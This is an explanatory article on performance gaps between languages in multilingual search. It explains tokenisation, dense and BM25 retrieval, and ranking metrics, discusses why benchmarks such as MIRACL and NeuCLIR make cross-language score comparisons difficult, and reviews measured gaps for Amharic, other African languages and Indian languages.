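# Performance gaps between languages in multilingual search, and whether they are a fairness harm

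## Search across languages and what makes a language low-resource

Multilingual retrieval is search in which one model handles several languages. Web search engines, library catalogues and chatbots that look things up before answering can all depend on it. Companies sell these models as ready for a hundred languages or more, but the quality of results varies considerably by language. People who search in Amharic or Yoruba often get worse results than people who search in English, and documents in those languages can rank lower than their content warrants. The web already had a language imbalance in the 1990s, when, according to *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025), nearly four fifths of web content was in English but only a small minority of users were native English speakers.

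### From query to ranked list

Suppose one person types "When was the Battle of Adwa?" into a search engine and another types the same question in Amharic, "የአድዋ ጦርነት መቼ ተካሄደ?" Amharic is the working language of Ethiopia's federal government and is written in the Ge'ez script. A typical modern search system processes both queries in the same steps.

The system begins by cutting the query into tokens, the units on which the model operates. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte. The vocabulary, or list of possible tokens, comes from a large body of text. Strings that are frequent in that text become single tokens, and rare strings stay in pieces. A vocabulary based mostly on English text therefore handles "battle" in one token but may need several for its Amharic equivalent. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 on parallel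 translations of the same sentences and counted 7.4 times as many tokens per word in Amharic as in English. The ratio for a whole passage is somewhat lower, because Amharic needs fewer words to say the same thing. Token counts also vary between search models. Mekonnen, Alemneh and de Rijke (2025), in *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval*, ran one eight-word Amharic sentence through two of them. A model for Amharic alone produced 12 tokens, and Arctic Embed 2.0, a large multilingual model, produced 19.

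Next, an embedding model turns the tokens into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Many models compute one vector h for each of the T tokens, take their average, (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T, and scale the result to length 1. Developers train the model, usually by contrastive training on pairs of matching texts, to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. If training worked equally well in both languages, the English and Amharic questions about Adwa get nearly the same vector.

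The system has already embedded every passage in its collection, so it searches for the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. It scores a passage p for a query q by the dot product of their vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them when both vectors have length 1. Software such as the FAISS library finds the highest-scoring passages quickly, even among millions. This method is called dense retrieval.

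Dense retrieval is fast because the system computes the query and passage vectors separately, but for the same reason it can miss details. For a query about whether a planned protest was *not* held, Mekonnen and colleagues' model gave a high rank to a passage reporting that it was held. Many systems therefore add a reranker, often a cross-encoder, which is a model that reads the query and one passage together and outputs a relevance score. Cross-encoders are too slow to run on a whole collection, so they only reorder the top of the list. Alemneh, Mekonnen and de Rijke (2026), in *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer*, reranked the top 50 passages for each Amharic query and raised MRR@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a relevant result near the top, from 0.774 to 0.830. The reranker could not move up a passage that the first search had ranked 51st or lower. In retrieval-augmented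 generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from the top passages, so it also cannot draw on a passage that the search step missed.

### Matching words and matching vectors

Embeddings are a fairly recent arrival. The older standard, BM25, compares words and needs no training. It scores a document d for a query q by adding up, over each query word t:

IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) )

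Here f(t,d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, IDF(t) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection, and |d| / avgdl is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how strongly the score penalizes long documents.

BM25 works in any language that software can split into words, but it needs the words to match. In Amharic, የአድዋ means "of Adwa" and በአድዋ means "at Adwa". Unless the software strips the prefixes, BM25 treats these as unrelated words, so a query containing one won't match the name in a passage containing the other. A good embedding model places both forms close together, but a poor one may not, and then BM25 works better. On the Amharic test of Alemneh and colleagues, BM25 reached an MRR@10 of 0.612 and beat four of the five multilingual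 embedding models that had not been fine-tuned on Amharic queries and their matching passages. Many of the test's queries are news headlines, which tend to share words with their articles, so the test probably overstates BM25's performance a little.

The two methods make different mistakes, and combining them often helps. *Evaluating Embedding APIs for Information Retrieval* (Kamalloo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results on Hindi queries from MIRACL, a test collection covering 18 languages. BM25 had an nDCG@10 (a score from 0 to 1 for the top ten results) of 0.458, a multilingual embedding model from Cohere had 0.493, and a weighted mix of the two had 0.623.

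### Monolingual, cross-lingual and mixed-language search

In monolingual search, the query and the documents are in the same language, as when the Amharic question about Adwa is used to search Amharic documents. In cross-lingual search, they are in different languages, as when the same question is used to search an English encyclopedia. In mixed-language search, the collection has documents in several languages, and the system ranks them all in one list. Usage of these terms varies. Goworek and colleagues, for example, apply "cross-lingual" to any search whose documents are in one or more languages other than the query's.

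BM25 cannot do cross-lingual search without translation, since an Amharic query and an English document share hardly any words. Dense retrieval can if the model has learned one vector space for both languages. In mixed-language search, Amharic and English passages compete for places in the same ranking, and some systems show a language preference, ranking a document higher because of its language rather than its relevance.

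Some test collections do not support all three kinds of search. An older Amharic collection, 2AIRTC, has 12,583 documents and 240 search topics, with each topic in both Amharic and English. A researcher can therefore search the same documents with the same question in either language, and any difference in the results comes from the query language.

### Scoring a ranked list

To score a search system, researchers need queries and a record of which passages are relevant to each. Suppose the collection holds four passages relevant to the Adwa question, A to D, and the system ranks A 2nd, B 5th, C 40th and D outside the top 100.

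| Relevant passage | Rank | nDCG@10 | MRR@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | adds 0.631 | 1/2 | found |
| B | 5 | adds 0.387 | no effect | found |
| C | 40 | adds 0 | no effect | found |
| D | below 100 | adds 0 | no effect | missed |
| Score for this query | | 1.018 / 2.562 = 0.40 | 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) depends only on the first relevant result for each query. Each query scores 1 divided by that result's rank, or 0 if the top ten contain nothing relevant, and the scores are averaged over queries. Recall@100 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top hundred, so it suits the first stage of a system that reranks afterwards.

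Normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results (nDCG@10) gives more credit to relevant passages that rank higher. Each relevant passage at rank i in the top ten adds 1 / log₂(i + 1) to a sum, and dividing that sum by the highest possible sum gives a score between 0 and 1. Here the highest possible sum is 2.562, with the four relevant passages in the first four places. Where judges grade passages by how relevant they are, the grade replaces the 1 in the numerator. For all three measures, researchers report the average over many queries.

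Search scores depend on which passages are labelled relevant, and low-resource languages often have few such labels. In the Amharic test by Alemneh and colleagues, each query is a headline, and only the article it came from is labelled relevant. Recall for each query is therefore either 0 or 1, and another article that answers the query just as well counts as a mistake. Absolute scores on such a test tend to be low, and the gap between two systems may be larger or smaller than a full set of judgments would show.

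### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is usually one with little digital text, few labelled datasets or few language tools. Web text is the easiest of these to count. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes snapshots of a large part of the web. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists the shares of six languages in a snapshot from early 2025. English had 43.37%, Spanish 4.64%, French 4.52%, Arabic 0.66%, Hindi 0.20% and Yoruba 0.0009%, so there was roughly 48,000 times as much English as Yoruba.

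Shares like these decline gradually with no obvious breaks, so researchers who want to group languages into classes have to choose cutoffs. Ojewale and colleagues, who test language models rather than search, call Arabic and Hindi medium-resource based on their Common Crawl shares. Kamalloo and colleagues instead count Wikipedia articles, classing a language as low-resource if it has fewer than 200,000 and high-resource if it has more than 600,000. By that rule, Arabic is high-resource, while Hindi and Thai are low-resource. *VisR-Bench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding the right page in long PDF documents, gives Arabic, Finnish and Vietnamese as examples of low-resource languages but states no criterion.

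| Language | Kamalloo and colleagues: Wikipedia articles | Ojewale and colleagues: Common Crawl share | Chen and colleagues: no stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | high | high | well-resourced |
| Arabic | high | medium | low |
| Finnish | medium | not covered | low |
| Hindi | low | medium | not covered |
| Thai | low | not covered | not covered |
| Yoruba | low | extremely low | not covered |

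How a study classifies languages can change its conclusion. Kamalloo and colleagues found that Cohere's embedding model did particularly well on their low-resource group, whereas Chen and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply on theirs. The tests differ in many ways, and raw scores are hard to compare across languages, but the two studies put Arabic in opposite groups. A class may also include languages that have little in common. Hindi and Yoruba are both low-resource by Wikipedia count, although Hindi has more than 200 times Yoruba's share of the Common Crawl snapshot.

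Calling a language low-resource without stating a criterion can also lead to circular reasoning. If the label is applied because models do badly in a language, it cannot explain why they do badly. The strongest model that Chen and colleagues tested put the right page first for 12% of Arabic questions and 55% of Croatian ones. Croatian has a far smaller Wikipedia than Arabic, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest Arabic's rich morphology, complex script and right-to-left reading order as causes.

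The meaning of "low-resource" is unclear well beyond search. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers on language technology, reports four overlapping grounds for the label: social and political conditions, people and devices, "artifacts" such as datasets and software, and how much say a community has in what others build for it. The papers that pointed to missing data variously referred to labelled examples, raw text or benchmarks. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" because "low-resource" suggests a permanent property of the language rather than a state that can change. "Low-resource" remains the common term, and it is harmless enough if researchers state what they counted in each study.

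Languages with more speakers do not always have more data or digital tools. Amharic has more than 58 million first- and second-language speakers, yet the Amharic models of Mekonnen and colleagues started from only 300 million tokens of text, against 3.3 billion for the original English BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Quechua has millions of speakers and few tools. Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, has more digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000. The number of speakers gives some idea of how many people a bad search engine affects, and the amount of data is one of several clues to how bad it is likely to be.

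### Searchers and documents

Unequal search can affect both the people who search and the people who write and publish documents, and evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other. Searchers are affected if someone who asks in Amharic gets worse results than someone who asks in English, which can happen in all three kinds of search. Writers and publishers are affected if an Amharic passage ranks lower than its relevance deserves when it competes with passages in other languages. This can happen only in mixed-language search, because a purely Amharic collection has no passages in other languages.

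The answers can differ. Suppose the Amharic speaker also reads English, and the system answers the Adwa question with excellent English pages but puts equally good Amharic pages on the third screen of results. The searcher gets what she wanted, but the Ethiopian historian who wrote one of the Amharic pages loses a reader. If the searcher does not read English, the same ranking fails both of them.

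The basic scores do not distinguish these cases. Suppose that in the ranked list above, A and B are English passages and C and D are Amharic. The nDCG@10 is 0.40. If the languages were swapped, so that the Amharic passages ranked 2nd and 5th and the English ones ranked below them, the score would still be 0.40, because the formula uses only rank and relevance.

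## Why raw scores in different languages cannot be compared directly

On MIRACL, a test collection covering 18 languages, search models often score higher in languages with little text than in English. IBM's Granite Team (2025), in *Granite Embedding Models*, reported nDCG@10 scores for multilingual-e5-base, an openly available embedding model. It scored 0.753 in Thai, 0.716 in Arabic, 0.711 in Swahili and 0.706 in Yoruba, which has hardly any text on the web, but only 0.512 in English. English ranked 16th of the 18 languages, ahead of Indonesian and French. IBM's own multilingual model scored 0.733 in Thai and 0.494 in English, even though the 12 languages it was fine-tuned for included English but not Thai.

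These models probably don't understand Thai better than English. In *Mr. TyDi*, MIRACL's predecessor, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mDPR, an embedding model, only on English questions, yet its MRR@100 was 0.260 in Arabic and 0.162 in English. BM25, which matches words and has no training that could favour one language, scored 0.401 in Thai and 0.140 in English. Word matching does suit some languages better than others, but a difference that large suggests the English test is harder.

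The questions in Mr. TyDi, and many of those in MIRACL, come from an earlier question-answering test, *TyDi QA*. Its creators, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), asked whether scores can be compared across languages and answered "Unfortunately, no". Each language has its own questions, annotators and Wikipedia, and the Wikipedias differ in size and quality.

### How MIRACL works

Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2023) hired 31 native speakers to build the *MIRACL* collection in two phases. In the first, an annotator read the opening 100 words of a random Wikipedia article in their language and wrote a question that those words did not answer. The annotators had not yet seen any search results, so they could not fit their questions to what a system would find.

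In the second phase, three systems searched the Wikipedia in each question's language: BM25, mDPR and mColBERT, a neural model that stores several vectors per passage instead of one. Each system retrieved 1,000 passages per question. The team rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, averaged them, and gave the top ten passages to an annotator, who marked each one as relevant or not. If the annotator found nothing relevant, the team discarded the question. The work took about 10,000 hours and produced 726,000 judgments on 78,000 questions.

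Eleven of MIRACL's languages were already in Mr. TyDi. For the older questions in these languages, annotators also judged passages that BM25 had found to be similar to those labelled relevant in Mr. TyDi (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2022, *Making a MIRACL*). MIRACL uses Wikipedia snapshots from 2019 for these eleven languages and from 2022 for the seven new ones.

This procedure gives each language a realistic test of its own, but nothing in it makes the 18 tests equally hard.

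### Collection size

The English collection has 32,893,221 passages, about 250 times as many as the Swahili collection's 131,924. Every irrelevant passage is a chance for the model to make a mistake, so a larger collection is harder to search.

Suppose a model is equally good in both languages, in the sense that each irrelevant passage has a one-in-a-million chance of outranking the right one. The expected number that do so is the size of the collection times that chance:

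- Swahili: 131,924 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.13
- English: 32,893,221 × 0.000001 ≈ 33

If the mistakes are independent, the right passage comes first for about 88% of Swahili questions. With one relevant passage per question, nDCG@10 is about 0.95. In English the right passage typically lands around rank 34, outside the top ten, so nDCG@10 is close to 0 even though the model's error rate is the same in both languages.

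This example is exaggerated, because most of the extra English passages are about something else and have almost no chance of outranking the right one. A large Wikipedia may also answer the same question in several places, which makes a good passage easier to find.

The scores loosely fit the idea that larger collections are harder to search. English, German, French and Spanish, the four languages with more than ten million passages, all score between 0.497 and 0.521 with multilingual-e5-base. Of the six languages with fewer than 600,000 passages, five score above 0.70, and the sixth, Hindi, scores 0.583. But Indonesian and Finnish have collections of similar size, 1.4 and 1.9 million passages, and score 0.510 and 0.743, so size explains only part of the difference. Randomly cutting the English collection down to Swahili's size, while keeping the relevant passages, and rerunning the same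 model would test the effect of size directly.

### Different questions

Annotators wrote their questions after reading random articles, so the topics depend on what each Wikipedia covers. The mix of question types can shift even within one language. In English, 25% of the new questions that the MIRACL annotators wrote for the final test are "which" questions, against 1% to 2% of those from Mr. TyDi. "When" questions make up 6% of the new questions and 20% to 26% of those from Mr. TyDi. Zhang and colleagues had followed the earlier procedure closely and concluded that exact replication is hard. Questions written by different annotators in different languages probably differ at least as much.

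Discarding questions without a relevant passage also changes each language's test by a different amount. When the MIRACL team reused Mr. TyDi's development questions, it dropped 30% of the Korean ones (303 became 213) but only 9% of the English ones (878 became 799). The discarded questions are likely to be harder than average, so dropping more of them probably raises a language's score.

Some of the discarded questions were reasonable. One Yoruba annotator asked how big a tennis court is, and the team could not find the answer in the Yoruba Wikipedia. A Yoruba speaker who searches for this gets nothing useful, but the failure does not lower any system's score, because MIRACL only measures how well systems find answers that exist. The small size of the Swahili and Yoruba Wikipedias makes ranking easier, but it also means that searchers can find fewer answers in them.

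### Unjudged passages

Nobody can read 33 million passages for every question, so annotators judge only a few. MIRACL has about nine judgments per question and, as in the Amharic headline test, counts every other passage as irrelevant. Mr. TyDi has only about one judgment per question. For "Which is the largest marine animal?", its labels cover passages from a single Wikipedia article, although other articles also give the answer.

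Suppose a new model ranks an unlabelled passage with the right answer first and the only labelled passage second. A reader would be satisfied, but the model's nDCG@10 for that question is 0.631 instead of 1. Galuščáková, Oard and Nair (2021) warn in *Cross-language Information Retrieval* that a better system can get a worse score on an older collection for this reason. The loss is probably greater in English, where more passages are likely to answer the same question, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it by language.

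The missing labels are not random either, because the annotators saw only passages that the ensemble selected. The ensemble's two neural models both started from multilingual BERT (mBERT), a language model pre-trained on about a hundred languages, and were fine-tuned only on English search data. Their contribution varied greatly by language. In Indonesian, BM25 found 90% of the labelled relevant passages in its top hundred, and mDPR found 57%. In Chinese, BM25 found 56% and mDPR 94%. The Indonesian labels may therefore favour passages that share words with the question, which would lower the score of any embedding model. Alternatively, mDPR may be poor at Indonesian, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

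These problems matter much less when researchers compare two systems in the same language, since both face the same questions, passages and missing labels. Zhang and colleagues expected more complete judgments in Mr. TyDi to change the absolute scores but not the main findings about which systems do better. Comparisons between languages need either a test that holds more factors constant or a reference point within each language.

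### Parallel tests

A parallel test set has the same content in every language, which removes differences in topic and collection size. Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, has a few hundred short passages and their questions in 122 language variants. Researchers can turn it into a search test by asking a model to find the right passage for each question. But the collection is so small that a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would search millions of passages.

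MKQA has the same 10,000 questions and answers in 26 languages, but it has no parallel documents. If a system searches each language's own Wikipedia, the collections differ in size and content. Systems are scored on whether the text they retrieve contains the expected answer, which is why Zhang and colleagues do not consider MKQA a true retrieval dataset.

Giving every language the same questions can reverse the order of some languages' scores. The Granite Team also ran multilingual-e5-base on Mintaka, a set of questions that translators put into eight languages. French scored 0.309, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese scored between 0.227 and 0.231, about a quarter lower. On MIRACL, the same model scores higher in all three than in French.

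Translated questions reflect the interests of the people who first asked them, so a Swahili score on a test translated from English measures how well a system handles English speakers' questions in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues cite an MKQA question about who starred in *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, which an English or Thai speaker is more likely to ask than a Swahili speaker. A filter for local topics would not catch this question, because it isn't tied to any country. They add that MKQA's answers are mostly names and other simple values, so the test covers few of the ways in which languages differ.

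### Translation errors

Translation errors can also create an apparent gap between languages. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, not search. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English but only 80.0% in French. A shortage of French text was unlikely to explain this, so the team checked the test itself and found two kinds of fault.

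Some translations changed the problem. In one German version, a discount on "every second glass" became a discount on each additional glass, and in another, "5 less" became "5 times less". The program that extracted the models' answers also expected English number formats, so it misread the French "2.000" (two thousand) and failed on Bengali digits.

Reading French numbers correctly raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose, because a few of the original problems were wrong or ambiguous. The gap between the two languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is three questions out of 250. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali.

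Some gaps remained after all the corrections. The smaller open model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. The strongest models now solve nearly every problem in MGSM, so it can no longer reveal differences between them, though Peter and colleagues note that a harder test might.

Search tests can have similar faults. A mistranslated question can make the labelled passage the wrong answer, and a test that looks for an answer string can miss a date or number written in a local format. The mathematics results cannot show how much these faults affect MKQA or Belebele scores.

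### Shared topics

The NeuCLIR track uses the same questions in each language but documents by native writers. It ran from 2022 to 2024 at TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. The documents are news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian, all from the same web crawl and mostly from the same five years. There are 3.2 million documents in Chinese, 2.2 million in Persian and 4.6 million in Russian, so the largest collection is only about twice the size of the smallest.

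*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) describes the first year's procedure. Assessors wrote topics in English and searched the collections to check that each topic had some relevant documents but not too many. Translators then put the topics into the three languages as a native speaker would phrase them, and a language expert checked the result. After the participating teams ran their systems, assessors read at least the top 25 documents from every run in their original language.

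*NeuCLIRBench* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2025) merges the three years into one benchmark of about 150 topics per language. BM25 scores almost the same in each language, with an nDCG@20 of 0.391 in Chinese, 0.391 in Persian and 0.408 in Russian. On MIRACL, however, BM25's nDCG@10 is 0.180 in Chinese, about half its Persian score of 0.333.

Because the three tests look about equally hard for BM25, a large drop in one language suggests a weakness in the model. RepLlama, an embedding model built on Meta's LLaMA, scores 0.326 in Chinese, 0.335 in Russian and 0.110 in Persian. Lawrie and colleagues also report the share of each system's top 20 documents that have relevance judgments, which helps to rule out missing labels as the cause. For RepLlama the share is 73% in Chinese but 31% in Persian, so unjudged relevant documents might explain a small part of the drop.

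The same topic can be harder to search in one language than in another. One 2022 topic was about corruption during the construction of the Vostochny Cosmodrome, a Russian launch site. It was among the easiest topics in Russian and very hard in Persian, and the Chinese collection had no relevant documents for it.

Agreement between assessors can also vary by language. In the first year, a second assessor relabelled a sample of documents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.557 in Chinese, 0.541 in Russian and 0.151 in Persian. The Persian sample covered only eight topics, but it suggests that Persian scores depend heavily on who judged the documents.

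NeuCLIRBench's English results do not belong in the comparison because they come from machine translations of all three collections merged together. The English test therefore has about ten million documents, and their text is unnatural. The design is also expensive, and the benchmark covers no language with as little text as Yoruba or Amharic.

### In-language references

The remaining approach compares a model with another system on each language's own test. That system's score, the in-language reference, is the best that a system built for the language has reached on the test. Both scores come from the same questions, passages and labels, so much of the difference in difficulty between tests cancels out.

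One simple way to compare languages is to measure a model against BM25 in each language, as Zhang and colleagues did on Mr. TyDi. The English-trained mDPR had a higher raw score in Arabic than in English, but it reached 71% of BM25's score in Arabic and 107% in English. In Thai it reached 32%, and in Swahili 18%. BM25 is a flawed baseline, however, because its own quality varies by language. For example, the search software had no language-specific word processing for Swahili or Telugu, and a weak BM25 makes the other model look better.

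For MIRACL, Zhang and colleagues provide an mDPR model fine-tuned separately for each language, which is a closer match to an in-language reference. The table shows multilingual-e5-base's score divided by that model's score.

| Language | multilingual-e5-base (nDCG@10) | In-language mDPR (nDCG@10) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.512 | 0.413 | 1.24 |
| Thai | 0.753 | 0.628 | 1.20 |
| Arabic | 0.716 | 0.649 | 1.10 |
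| Swahili | 0.711 | 0.644 | 1.10 |
| Telugu | 0.751 | 0.781 | 0.96 |

Among the 16 languages that have such a model, English ranks 14th by raw score and 5th by ratio. Telugu has the second-highest raw score but the lowest ratio, the only one below 1.

The ratios depend on the quality of the reference system. In 15 of the 16 languages the multilingual model beats this mDPR, which builds on the older mBERT, so a better in-language system must be possible. Such a system is hardest to build where training data is scarce, and a weak reference makes the gap look smaller than it is. MIRACL has no training questions in Yoruba, so the table's method cannot be used for it. A ratio of 1 would mean only that a multilingual model matches the best in-language system, and both could still serve their users badly. Amharic is one of the few low-resource languages with its own recent search models to use as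 a reference.

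## How large the gaps are in current systems

Amharic is one of the most thoroughly measured low-resource languages. Alemneh and colleagues ran multilingual and Amharic-only models on the same test, so each multilingual score can be compared with the Amharic-only scores.

### The Amharic study

The test uses about 6,800 of 68,000 pairs of a query and a matching passage, and the other nine tenths were for training. The pairs come from AmQA (a question-answering dataset), the Amharic Wikipedia and two news collections. The test includes headlines matched with their articles and AmQA questions matched with the paragraphs that answer them.

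Alemneh and colleagues tested five multilingual embedding models zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning on these Amharic pairs. They ran each model with the instructions its developers recommend, which can matter a lot. Microsoft's Harrier model scored 0.545 in nDCG@10 without its instruction and 0.619 with it. The researchers then fine-tuned two of the five on the Amharic training pairs, and also trained new search models that started from Amharic-only language models.

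| Model | Training | Parameters (millions) | MRR@10 | Right passage in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | none | 0.612 | 78.9% |
| EmbeddingGemma | multilingual, zero-shot | 300 | 0.448 | 62.1% |
| GTE multilingual base | multilingual, zero-shot | 305 | 0.557 | 75.5% |
| Harrier | multilingual, zero-shot | 270 | 0.576 | 75.3% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | multilingual, zero-shot | 560 | 0.603 | 79.1% |
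| Arctic Embed 2.0 | multilingual, zero-shot | 568 | 0.653 | 84.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | multilingual, fine-tuned | 300 | 0.718 | 86.2% |
| Harrier | multilingual, fine-tuned | 270 | 0.760 | 90.3% |
| Embed-Base-Amharic | Amharic only | 110 | 0.774 | 90.7% |
| ColBERT-Base-Amharic | Amharic only | 110 | 0.803 | 93.0% |

The best zero-shot model, Arctic Embed 2.0, left the right passage out of its top ten results for about 15% of queries. ColBERT-Base-Amharic, which has a fifth as many parameters, did so for 7%.

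The best zero-shot model scores about 19% lower than the Amharic model (0.653 against 0.803), and the best fine-tuned model scores 5.4% lower. Alemneh and colleagues report the zero-shot gap as 23%, but that is how much higher the Amharic model scores than the zero-shot model. Their 5.4% figure for the fine-tuned model does use the Amharic model as the base.

Part of the remaining 5% comes from the design of the models. ColBERT-Base-Amharic stores one vector per token, while Embed-Base-Amharic and all the multilingual models in the test store one vector per passage. Arctic Embed 2.0 is 16% behind Embed-Base-Amharic, and the fine-tuned Harrier is less than 2% behind it.

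### Language or subject matter

Before the test, the Amharic-only models had trained on about 61,000 headline-article pairs from the same sources, while the zero-shot models had no practice matching these outlets' headlines to their articles. This advantage is not specific to Amharic. An English model trained on 61,000 English headlines would probably also beat a general-purpose model on more headlines from the same outlets.

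Before fine-tuning, Harrier was 0.198 behind Embed-Base-Amharic in MRR@10, and fine-tuning closed 0.184 of that gap. The improvement combines better Amharic search with familiarity with these sources, and the study has no English version of the test to separate the two. One would be fairly easy to build, because XL-SUM, one of the two news collections, covers 44 languages, including English. If fine-tuning on English headlines brought a similar gain, most of the Amharic gap would come from subject matter.

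An older model's score in the study also suggests that Amharic pre-training alone is not enough. The 2025 embedding model by Mekonnen and colleagues is Amharic-only and has 110 million parameters, the same as Embed-Base-Amharic, but its search training data came from a single news source. It scored 0.657, almost the same as Arctic Embed 2.0.

Someone who runs an Amharic news archive today and installs the best multilingual model unmodified gets a score of 0.653, while a much smaller model could give them 0.803. Alemneh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how much of this difference would appear in other low-resource languages.

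### African languages beside English

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses 93 health documents from the World Health Organization's website, in English and in human translations into ten African languages. Annotators wrote 848 claims about these documents in English, and native speakers translated the claims too. Given a claim, a search system has to find the relevant documents in the same language.

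The table gives nDCG@10 for two of the models on this task. The amounts of text come from MADLAD, a large multilingual web collection. The last column gives nDCG@3 for a related task, in which BM25 picks out the relevant sentences within a document.

| Language | Text in MADLAD (MB) | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | BM25, finding sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | not listed | 0.629 | 0.582 | 0.781 |
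| Swahili | 2,400 | 0.517 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Oromo | 88 | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.379 |
| Wolof | 5 | 0.464 | 0.386 | 0.446 |
| Amharic | 509 | 0.426 | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| Hausa | 630 | 0.372 | 0.208 | 0.387 |
| Yoruba | 239 | 0.313 | 0.234 | 0.223 |
| Average of all ten African languages | | 0.424 | 0.318 | 0.381 |

On average, the African languages score 33% below English with the E5 model and 45% below it with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Yoruba, which has about 46 million speakers, gets half the English score with E5.

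The measured gaps are probably larger than the real ones. On the sentence task, BM25, which needs no training, scores 51% lower on average in the African languages than in English, and the two embedding models score 46% and 53% lower. A likely reason is that annotators wrote the English claims while looking at the English documents, so the two share many words. Translators handled the African-language claims and documents separately and may have chosen different words for the same thing. BM25's trouble with prefixes and suffixes probably adds to its gap. Azime and colleagues do not report BM25 on the document task, so it is hard to say how much of the gap there has the same cause.

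The amount of text available in each African language explains little of how the languages rank. Wolof, with 5 MB in MADLAD, scores higher than Hausa, with 630 MB. Translators may have kept French or English medical terms in some languages, which would make those texts easier for the models, but Azime and colleagues did not test this.

Their second test uses native news and Wikipedia articles instead of translations. There, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.563 in Amharic and 0.426 in English. As in MIRACL, each language has its own questions and documents, so the higher Amharic score doesn't show that the model is better at Amharic.

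Belebele, the parallel reading test, allows a wider comparison of models. Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025), in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, used it as a search test in nine African languages, with scores out of 100. The table compares BGE-M3, an openly available model from 2024, with Google's Gemini Embedding.

| Language | BGE-M3 | Gemini Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 87.9 | 92.7 |
| Amharic | 80.0 | 91.1 |
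| Hausa | 75.5 | 86.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 65.6 | 86.0 |
| Igbo | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| Yoruba | 60.8 | 75.0 |
| Oromo | 58.9 | 68.2 |

The gap between Swahili and Amharic shrank from about 8 points to less than 2, and Kinyarwanda gained 20 points. Oromo, with about 37 million speakers, remains 24 points behind Swahili. Belebele is a small collection, so part of the narrowing at the top is because a model that already scores 88 has little room to improve. The comparison has no English scores.

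Uemura and colleagues give results by language for four models, and Amharic ranked second-best of the nine languages with all four. Many other African languages are therefore likely to do worse than Amharic, at least with these models.

Larger models do not always do better in these languages. In the Qwen3 family, the average score rose with size, from 46.3 for the smallest model to 68.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model. But multilingual-e5-large-instruct, with 560 million parameters, scored 75.7.

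### Hindi and other Indian languages

Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a broad set of search tests. *Hindi-BEIR* (Acharya, Murthy and colleagues, 2024) brings together 15 of them, on subjects from finance to climate claims. Nine are machine translations of English test sets. To filter out bad translations, the team translated each Hindi text back into English and dropped it if the result differed too much from the original.

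In 14 of the sets, both the queries and the documents are in Hindi. Across these, BGE-M3 has a mean nDCG@10 of 0.467, multilingual E5 0.404 and BM25 0.391. BM25 beats both embedding models on four sets, including scientific claims and long documents. Scores vary much more between subjects than between models. BGE-M3 scores 0.142 at predicting which papers a scientific article cites and 0.874 on questions about Wikipedia.

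Acharya and colleagues conclude that the models do worse in Hindi than in English, but their results table has only Hindi scores. Published English scores for the original sets are not directly comparable, because the translation filter removed some of the texts and so changed the tests.

Comparisons among Indian languages are on firmer ground. *IndicRAGSuite* (2025) has a benchmark for 13 of them, derived from MS MARCO, an English collection of web search queries. Scores are mean reciprocal ranks:

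| Language | multilingual-e5-small | multilingual-e5-base | multilingual-e5-large | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Bengali | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Tamil | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gujarati | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Assamese | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Assamese scores 32% below Hindi with the smallest E5 model and 13% below it with the largest. Choosing a small model to save money therefore mostly hurts Assamese speakers.

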